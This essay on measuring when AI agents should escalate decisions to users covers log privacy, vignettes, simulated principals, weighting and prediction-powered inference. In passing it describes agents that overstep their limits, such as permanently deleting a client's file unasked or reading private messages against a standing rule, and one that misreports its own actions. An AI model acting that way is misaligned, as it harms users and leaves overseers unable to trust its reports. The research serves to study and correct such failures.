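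*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) relied more on public availability. It combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that the researchers found by searching GitHub for chat histories exported by another tool, SpecStory. Developers who commit such files have made them public, but may not have expected researchers to classify their complaints.

Public datasets also get copied and reused, so a developer who later regrets sharing their transcripts can't delete every copy. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), for example, built a new dataset from SWE-chat. It ran a further round of redaction for details such as email addresses, although Baumann and colleagues had already redacted the original.

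Public logs also have a gap that matters for escalation. Entire's transcripts reach the repository only if the developer saves some of the resulting work, so SWE-chat lacks sessions in which the developer threw everything away. These probably include some in which the agent did something so unwelcome that the developer gave up. The average success rating for recorded sessions was 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a zero.

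### Analysing logs without reading them

A company can reduce the exposure by letting a model read the logs and showing people only the overall patterns. Anthropic's system for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. It works in four main steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
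2. Software groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings, and discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different users.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Analysts see the groups that remain. According to Anthropic, its employees get no access to raw conversations through Clio. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, the system recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. That is about a twentieth of a cent per conversation, some 10,000 times less than a $5 scenario evaluation. Agent sessions would cost more because they are often much longer than chats.

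In return, researchers give up the ability to check the labels against the records. This is a particular problem for rare events. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible relies on labels from its model Claude. If Claude recognised every irreversible action but also mislabelled just 0.5% of the reversible ones, the true rate would be 0.3%. Finding 100 real cases would then take about 33,000 actions instead of 12,500. Anthropic validated its labels on internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the 8,000 or so actions that Claude had labelled irreversible.

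Some labels can be checked indirectly against automatically recorded data. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model labelled about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and more than 90% of those it labelled as creating or changing code had recorded code changes. This method can't validate an escalation label, because no automatic record shows whether a user wanted the agent to ask.

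The minimum group size protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it also hides unusual events. Anthropic acknowledges that its results leave out tasks performed by only a few customers. A request to delete a computer's main drive could be missing for the same reason.

Clio relies on several imperfect privacy safeguards, and they can fail together. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private information from a local copy of Clio that held synthetic medical chats.

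In 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and commissioned an additional privacy audit. Letting outsiders choose the questions makes the research more independent, but the institutions received only aggregate data, so they couldn't check the model's labels against the conversations. Anthropic also published the exact outputs they received.

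### Other ways to limit exposure

Labelling on the user's own device lets the person answering see more of the context without sharing it with the researcher. Software could ask the principal about a real deletion and send the researcher only the answer and a few facts, such as "permanent deletion, shared folder, 46th request today". Details such as the client's name would stay on the device. Entire already lets developers keep their transcripts local, so the necessary records can exist without anyone uploading them. But the researcher can't check whether the folder was really shared, or later examine a feature that the software didn't send.

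Donation gives researchers complete sessions from people who have agreed to share them. For *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, participants consented before providing their sessions and were told that the companies running the models would receive them. This consent is much clearer than SWE-chat's. The researchers also deleted the uploads after using them and released none of the sessions. Even so, people may withhold sessions that involve a client or an embarrassing mistake, and those are the ones in which they might have wanted the agent to ask.

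Redaction lets more people see a log, but it can hide why something in it mattered. If "client_cut.mp4" becomes "[REDACTED].mp4", a reviewer no longer knows that the video belonged to a client and may conclude that the agent was right to delete it. Replacing each name with a consistent description, such as "a file belonging to a client", would keep that information, but a person or a program has to read the original to write the description.

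A researcher can also have a model turn real cases into invented ones. *Babysitting AI Agents* gave a model 10 to 15 Reddit reports of each type of failure, asked for three scenarios based on them, and reviewed the results. This hides individual users quite well and produces more realistic cases than pure invention, but the scenarios still have the usual weaknesses of vignettes.

On-device labelling seems the best default for escalation, because the principal is the one who knows what they wanted. A few donated sessions could then show whether the software describes the cases correctly.

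### European data protection rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to logs that contain information about identifiable people, including third parties. Its purpose limitation rule requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. A company that stores logs so users can undo an agent's mistakes therefore can't assume it may also use those logs to train the agent. The regulation treats later scientific research as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place, but a company improving its own product may have trouble relying on that provision.

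Data minimisation requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. If an answer and five features are enough to study deletions, collecting a full transcript is hard to justify. This favours on-device labelling over collecting everything and deciding later what to use.

Workplace logs need extra care. The regulation allows member states to set more specific rules for employment, which must protect workers' dignity and address monitoring systems in particular. Consent must be freely given, and an employee may not feel free to refuse when their employer asks for logs. A log that shows when an agent should have asked also shows how quickly its user works and how carelessly they approve requests, so an employer could easily be tempted to use it to judge the user's performance.

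### Sensitive answers to imaginary questions

Vignettes expose less than logs, but they still carry some privacy risk. Someone who says they want an agent to ask before it opens messages from a psychiatrist or a trade union has revealed something about themselves, even if the messages are imaginary.

*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) combines data from five published surveys about privacy and AI. One covers how often people tell chatbots about their religion, political views or criminal record, and another covers who should be able to see mental-health information from a chatbot consultation. Two of the five public datasets omit participants' demographic details. In one survey, consent and anonymisation made people more willing to have their chat histories shared, but didn't fully make up for a recipient or purpose they disliked.

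Interviews can also put participants' privacy at risk. Anthropic tells participants in its AI-led interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude and that, depending on their choices, it may share interview data with outside researchers or journalists.

### Simulated principals

A model that could predict people's answers would avoid most of these costs, but the nine models that Flemings and Annavaram tested all did worse than guessing the most common answer to each question. The researchers gave each model details about a person, such as their experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, and asked it to answer the survey questions as that person would. On 9,400 answers from 1,000 people, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, while guessing the most common answer was right 48.8% of the time.

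| Survey | Most common answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for an AI agent | 54.0% | 42.7% |
| Chatbots in group chats | 37.4% | 36.4% |
| Sharing of chat histories | 55.6% | 41.8% |
| Personal data shared with chatbots | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| Health consultations with chatbots | 42.5% | 29.3% |
| Average | 48.8% | 40.4% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rule used real answers to the same questions, including those of the person being predicted, while the models had none. In Wu and colleagues' survey about the imaginary assistant, a person's own answer was only one of about 60 per question, so including it probably made little difference. The rule's main advantage was that it used other people's answers.

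Describing the person to the models raised average accuracy only slightly, from 35.3% to 38.6% across eight models. The models were least accurate for people with a lot of AI experience, at about 37% compared with 39–42% for the others. This is discouraging for simulating escalation preferences, since people who delegate work to agents tend to have such experience. Newer models may do better, but larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference among those tested.

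A simulator built from someone's own logs could be more accurate, because the logs are evidence of how that person treats their agent. *SWE-WhatIf* builds simulators of this kind to evaluate coding agents. It warns that they could be used to imitate those users elsewhere without their knowledge, so this method brings back the privacy problem that simulation was supposed to avoid.

Simulated answers may still help a researcher find confusing questions before paying people to answer them. A developer who needs labels would do better to ask a few dozen real people each question and use the most common answer, at least until the agent has some answers from its own principal.

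## Combining vignettes with records of real tasks

Vignettes isolate the features of a case, and records of real tasks show how often those features occur. A researcher who has both can turn real events into vignettes, or weight the answers to real prompts so that they represent everything the agent did. The researcher can also fit vignette answers and real choices in a single model, or use a few real answers to correct many predictions.

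### Replaying real decisions

To turn the Downloads task into a vignette, software can show the principal the log up to just before the deletion and ask whether they would want the agent to raise the deletion. The software can then change one detail and ask again, for example by supposing that the agent was about to move the video to the Trash instead. The principal doesn't have to imagine a folder or a client, and the researcher still controls which detail changes.

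*Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) used this method to study travel. An app recorded the trips of 100 people around Toronto and Montreal and used some of them to generate hypothetical choices. Someone who had driven to work, for example, might see the same journey by bus and say whether they would switch next time. The app picked trips partly by how often the person made them, to avoid asking repeatedly about similar ones. A study of agents could likewise avoid asking the same person about dozens of old installers.

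Starting from real work seems to make a case more convincing. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, an AI judge compared pairs of transcripts and picked the more realistic one. It picked model-written continuations of real coding sessions over other real sessions 42% of the time, and the original sessions over other real sessions 43% of the time. It picked scenarios that a model built from scratch only 29% of the time. But a case can look realistic to an AI judge and still fail to bring back what the principal was thinking.

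Karapanos (2012), in *Beyond Experience Sampling*, proposed using automatically recorded data to help people reconstruct their experiences without interrupting them. He left open which data bring back memories and how their presentation affects what people reconstruct. A list of file names may remind the principal of the client but not of how busy they were. If the software highlights the deletion in red, they may wrongly remember having worried about it.

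The principal may also remember how the task ended. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 medical supervisors to grade trainee doctors' decisions in written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the ending. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 if the patient recovered and 5.25 if the patient came to harm. The pass mark was 6, so the ending alone moved the average from a pass to a fail. The grades didn't change when supervisors graded each case again after writing feedback on it. *Using case vignettes*, a study of bias in acute medical care, warns that fuller files may increase hindsight bias because clinicians can search them for signs of the bad outcome. The software should therefore ask principals whether they remember how the task ended, so that the researcher can separately analyse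 answers from those who do.

If a principal has no suitable past decisions, a researcher can adapt other users' reports, as *Babysitting AI Agents* did with Reddit posts. Each of its scenarios was about 150 words long and described one type of failure, but 35% of the posts about failures described several. This kind of editing removes combinations of failures, such as an agent deleting a file and then misreporting what it did. The number of Reddit reports of a failure was almost uncorrelated with the number of study participants who had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03). Adapted reports are therefore useful for finding kinds of cases, but not for estimating how common they are.

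*SWE-WhatIf* automates replay. A new agent starts from the original code and opening request, and a simulated user steers it as the real user would have. The simulator infers what the user wanted from their messages and from outcomes they "implicitly accepted". Relying on implicit acceptance is risky when studying what users want escalated, because a principal who was at lunch when the agent deleted the video would also seem to have accepted the deletion.

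### Weighting randomly chosen prompts

A replay shows what someone wanted in one case. To estimate how often they want the agent to raise something, a researcher can prompt them about randomly chosen actions and weight each answer by the inverse of its probability of selection. An answer about an action that had a 2% chance of a prompt counts as 50 actions, because it stands in for about 49 others that the software didn't ask about. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

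estimated share = (1/N) × sum of (yᵢ / πᵢ) over the answered prompts,

where N is the total number of actions, yᵢ is 1 if the principal wanted action i raised and 0 if not, and πᵢ is that action's probability of a prompt. *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) gives the proof that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average across repeated samples.

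Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions. Software classifies 500 as risky, then selects half of those and 2% of the rest for questions.

| | Risky | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Probability of a prompt | 50% | 2% | |
| Prompts | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| Principal wanted it raised | 100 | 19 | 119 |
| Weight of each answer | 2 | 50 | |
| Estimated actions to raise | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |

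The weighted estimate is 1,150 / 10,000 = 11.5%. The raw share of "yes" answers is 119/440, or 27%, which is far too high because more than half of the prompts were about risky actions. After weighting, most of what the principal wanted raised came from actions the software had not classified as risky.

The estimate is less precise than 440 answers would suggest, because 950 of the 1,150 actions come from just 19 answers. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.5% to 15.5%. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard measure of this loss, the effective sample size:

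(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / 476,000, or about 210, so the 440 answers give about as much precision as 210 equally weighted ones. Moving 100 prompts from the risky actions to the others would narrow the margin of error from 4.0 to about 3.3 percentage points. But it would make the estimate for risky actions less precise, so the best split depends on which estimate the developer needs more.

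The method requires every action to have some chance of triggering a prompt, as *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) explains for surveys. It also requires people to answer the prompts. Suppose principals ignore 40 of the 190 prompts about other actions and say "yes" to 15 of the remaining 150. If the ignored prompts resemble the answered ones, the estimate is still 11.5%. If the principals would have said "no" to all 40, it falls to 9.5%, and if "yes" to all 40, it rises to 29.5%. People probably ignore prompts when they are busy, which is also when they least want questions, so 11.5% is more likely to be too high than too low.

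Correcting an ordinary log for selective labelling is harder, because the researcher must estimate the probability that each case was labelled instead of setting it, and the correction is only as accurate as the estimates. *Correctness Conditioning* measured how often AI models' written reasoning passed a test of faithfulness, at first counting only problems that the models had solved. Across all problems, the reasoning passed 50.7% of the time. Weighting the solved problems by estimated probabilities gave 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the error caused by leaving out the unsolved ones.

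### Fitting vignette answers and real choices together

Weighting uses only the real answers. Transport economists have long combined real choices ("revealed preferences") and imaginary ones ("stated preferences") in one model, using a method from Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*.

For escalation, let U be how strongly a person prefers a question to the agent's proceeding in silence, so that they answer "ask" if U is above zero. The model has one equation for each source:

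U(real) = a(real) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε(real)

U(vignette) = a(vignette) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε(vignette)

The x's are features of the case, such as permanence and price, and the β's are the weights people give them. Each source has its own baseline a, so people can be more cautious overall in vignettes than in real tasks. The ε's are random noise, covering everything the researcher didn't record. The crucial assumption is that the β's are the same in both equations.

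If V is U without the noise, a common choice for the probability of "ask" is

P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)) and P(vignette) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μV)).

The scale parameter μ is the amount of noise in real choices divided by the amount in vignette answers. A value below 1 means that the vignette answers are noisier. Suppose V is −1 if the agent moves a file to the Trash and +1 if it deletes the file permanently. In real choices, 27% of people want the agent to ask about moving the file to the Trash, and 73% want it to ask about permanent deletion. If μ is 0.5, the vignette percentages are 38% and 62%. Permanence seems to matter about half as much in the vignettes, although people give it the same weight in both settings. *The Role of the Scale Parameter* (Swait and Louviere, 1993) pointed out that marketing researchers often missed this effect when they compared weights from different sources.

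To test whether the sources share the same weights, a researcher fits the model to the real choices alone, to the vignette answers alone, and then to both with the same β's. Each fit has a log-likelihood L, which is closer to zero if the model fits better. The test statistic is

2 × [L(real) + L(vignette) − L(joint)].

If the weights are equal, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of shared weights minus one, because the joint model also estimates μ. A large value means that forcing the weights to be equal made the fit much worse.

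For *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada surveyed people who travelled by train, bus or car between two Japanese districts. They combined 255 real choices with 434 choices in imaginary scenarios, such as one with more frequent high-grade trains. The log-likelihoods were −149.25 for the real choices, −271.18 for the imaginary ones and −427.59 for the joint model, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2 × 7.16 = 14.3. This is above the 5% threshold of 7.8 for four shared weights, so the test rejects equal weights for real and imaginary choices. However, it treats all 434 imaginary choices as independent when they came from only about 114 people, so it may reject equality too easily.

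In *A Comparison of Elasticities*, Hensher and Louviere found a clearer mismatch in data on Australian commuters. When they applied the weights from hypothetical choices to real ones, the log-likelihood worsened from −266.30 to −320.06. If this happens with escalation data, the researcher can give the mismatched features separate weights for vignettes and real tasks, but the vignettes then provide little evidence of how much those features matter in practice.

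If the test is satisfactory, predictions should use the baseline from the real choices. The vignettes then help establish how much each feature matters, but they don't determine how often the agent asks. Morikawa and colleagues did this and predicted a current rail share of 73.5%, when the actual share was 73.6%. Using the real baselines guarantees a match with current behaviour, so this result isn't evidence that the model forecasts well.

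Adding vignettes may not help much with situations that already occur often. In the Canadian travel study, a model that used only real trips correctly predicted 82.0% of other real trips, and one that also used 622 imaginary choices predicted 81.8%. Imaginary choices are more valuable for options that people don't have yet, such as electric scooters in that study. An agent's developer could use them to study a new option, such as delaying each deletion by ten minutes so that the principal can object.

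A low μ can have causes other than careless answers to vignettes. In the Canadian study it was 0.298, but rose to 0.491 when the researchers kept only the real trips that had prompted an imaginary choice. They attribute much of the original gap to having 23 times as many real choices as imaginary ones. The mix of trips may also matter, because half of all recorded trips were walks, mostly short, and those are probably easy to predict.

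*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) does not assume shared weights. It uses people's stated answers to sort them into types, and learns about their choices only from real behaviour. Suppose half of an agent's users are cautious, and 80% of them want a question before a permanent deletion, compared with 30% of the relaxed half. The average across all users is 55%. But if cautious users rarely let the agent delete permanently, nine in ten real deletions may come from relaxed users, and the rate in the log will be 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%. A researcher can recover the 55% by using vignettes to sort users into the two groups, measuring each group's real choices, and giving the groups equal weight in the average.

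This works only if the vignettes capture the difference that matters and if some cautious users do let the agent delete permanently. The researcher also needs vignette answers and real choices from the same people, because separate samples give only a range of possible values. When Méango and colleagues applied the method to retirement, they estimated from people's stated answers that poor health raised the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The estimate from real choices was smaller, and the combined estimate was close to it.

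### Correcting a vignette-trained predictor

A developer with thousands of vignette answers can train a model to predict whether people would want a given action raised, then run it on every action in the log. This takes little effort, but the average prediction inherits any bias in the vignettes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to correct this bias with a small set of real labels. The corrected estimate is the average prediction over all actions, plus the average of (label − prediction) over a random subset that people have labelled.

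Suppose the model predicts that principals want 8% of all logged actions raised. In a random subset of 400 actions, it predicts 7%, but the principals say 11%. The model is therefore 4 percentage points too low on average, and the corrected estimate is

8% + (11% − 7%) = 12%.

The estimate is higher than the subset's own 11% because the predictions suggest that the random subset happened to contain a slightly lower proportion of matters worth raising than the full log.

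With the 400 labels alone, the margin of error would be about 3.1 percentage points. If the predictions explain 30% of the variation in the labels, adding them reduces the margin to about 2.6. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of labels saved is roughly equal to the share of variation explained, so about 280 labels with the predictions would give the same precision as 400 without them.

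*No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the correction may add more noise than it removes if predictions and labels are only weakly related. *PPI++* (2023) adds a parameter λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions. In the example, the estimate becomes 11% + λ × (8% − 7%), which is 12% if λ is 1 and 11% if λ is 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any λ fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, even if the predictions are biased. But researchers usually choose λ from the labels, which works poorly with only a handful of them. The formulas in *Power Analysis* also become unreliable with fewer than 20 labels, and at a rate of 11%, 20 labels would include only about two actions that the principal wanted raised.

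The predictor must not be trained on the same labels that are used to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this would make its errors look artificially small and the confidence intervals too narrow. In a simulation with 200 labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95% confidence intervals computed this way contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. A predictor trained only on vignettes avoids this problem. Without one, a researcher can split the real labels into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, as Zrnic and Candès (2023) propose in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. A similar procedure in the simulation raised the 87.1% to 94.0%.

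The researcher can give actions different chances of being in the random subset that gets labeled. Each prediction error is then divided by that action's probability of selection, as in inverse-probability weighting. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, recommend collecting more labels where the predictor is uncertain. According to *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), the ideal rule for estimating an average is to make the probability of a label proportional to the typical size of the prediction error.

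Targeted sampling can make the estimate less precise if the predictor is confidently wrong. Suppose the predictor gives an action a 2% chance of being worth raising, so the software asks about such actions only 1% of the time. If the principal says "yes", that one answer adds (1 − 0.02) / 0.01 = 98 actions to the total, almost one percentage point in a log of 10,000. In one comparison in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), extreme probabilities of this kind made targeted sampling less precise than asking about everything equally often. Setting a minimum probability of asking limits this problem. The researcher should set the probabilities before the study starts, because *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that estimating them from the study's own answers can make the answers depend on one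 another and complicate the analysis.

The correction applies to the average, not to individual actions, so the estimate of 12% would still be sound even if the predictor ranked two deletions in the wrong order. The method also can't fix errors in the labels. If tired principals approve actions without much scrutiny, it will correct the predictions towards those approvals.

### A study for one organisation

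Suppose 100 employees of a company use an agent for their own work, and the company wants to know what the agent should raise with them. Researchers could use factorial vignettes that vary the factors Salerno and colleagues found to influence practitioners' permission decisions, including scope, risk, the working environment and whether the user can undo the action. A randomly chosen half would answer the vignettes before the rest of the study and the other half afterwards, to check whether answering them changes how people supervise the agent.

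Every part of the study should use the same question and options, so that differences in the answers can't be due to wording. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* defined its three options identically in its advance questions and its standing rules. It also told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, which may make them less likely to choose "ask me first" just because it seems safe.

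Over the next four weeks, each employee would answer about one random prompt per working day, for up to 2,000 answers in total. The software would give every action at least a 1% or 2% chance of selection, record that chance, and ask about silent actions as well as the agent's questions. These answers would set the overall rates and correct a predictor trained on the vignettes. Answers from one person resemble one another, and *Power Analysis* leaves such grouped data to future work. The researchers should therefore calculate their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling employees, keeping each person's answers together.

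Blinded reviewers would look for matters that the agent should have raised but didn't. A useful model is *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, a study of health-insurance claims in which senior physicians checked 15 to 20 randomly chosen decisions by each claims reviewer and called each one "appropriate", "too lenient" or "too harsh". The physicians didn't know who had made the decision, and they never checked their own cases or those of colleagues at their own hospital. Reviewers of an agent would not know how the task ended or whether the principal had complained. Close colleagues would be harder to exclude, because they may be the only people who understand the work, so one colleague and one outsider could review each action separately.

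The review needs to include randomly chosen actions, even if software also suggests suspicious ones, because software can miss many problems. The classifier that *Babysitting AI Agents* used to find failures in Reddit posts was right about 95% of the labels it assigned, but it found only 66% of the labels that human annotators had assigned. The true figure may be lower than 66%, because the classifier had already flagged most of the posts in that test.

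Suppose the agent took 9,000 actions silently. Reviewers check 600 of them at random and flag 12, and the principals confirm that they wanted to hear about nine of those. At that rate of 1.5%, the agent failed to raise about 135 matters in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 250. The researchers should also ask the principals about a random sample of the actions that the reviewers didn't flag. If the principals wanted even one of 60 such actions raised, the estimate would more than double, although the new figure would be very uncertain because the increase would rest on a single answer.

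### Separate results and conflicting labels

The researchers should report the effects of features in vignettes, the weighted rates from prompts, and the missed cases from review as three separate results. Each describes a different set of cases, so an average of the three would have no clear meaning. The researchers should also give separate rates for under-escalation and over-escalation, and for requests for permission, requests for facts, and news. For the prompts, they should include the raw counts, the effective sample size, and the share that people ignored. They should also show how much employees differ.

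Some labels from vignettes will conflict with labels from real tasks. If a principal said "go ahead" in a vignette but wanted the agent to ask about a similar real file, the researchers should use the real answer to score the agent's decision about that file. The vignette answer is still worth keeping, because a pattern of such conflicts may reveal a feature that the vignettes left out.

If a reviewer and a principal disagree about what the principal wanted, the principal's answer should normally stand. But if the reviewer noticed a relevant fact that the principal missed, such as a client's access to the folder, the researchers should tell the principal and ask again. They should keep both answers, since only the first reflects what the principal knew at the time.

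A standing rule should be treated differently because it limits what the agent may do. If an employee has told the agent never to read private messages, and the agent reads one, it has overreached even if the employee later says that reading it was fine. The later answer is a reason to ask the employee whether to change the rule.

A principal will sometimes give different answers to the same question about the same action. Majority votes would hide that uncertainty, so the researchers should calculate the agent's score under both answers. Suppose 80 of 1,000 cases have conflicting labels and the agent handled 780 of the other 920 correctly. Its score is between 78% and 86%, so the company shouldn't replace the agent with a rival that scores 84% on the same cases until it has settled more of the conflicts.
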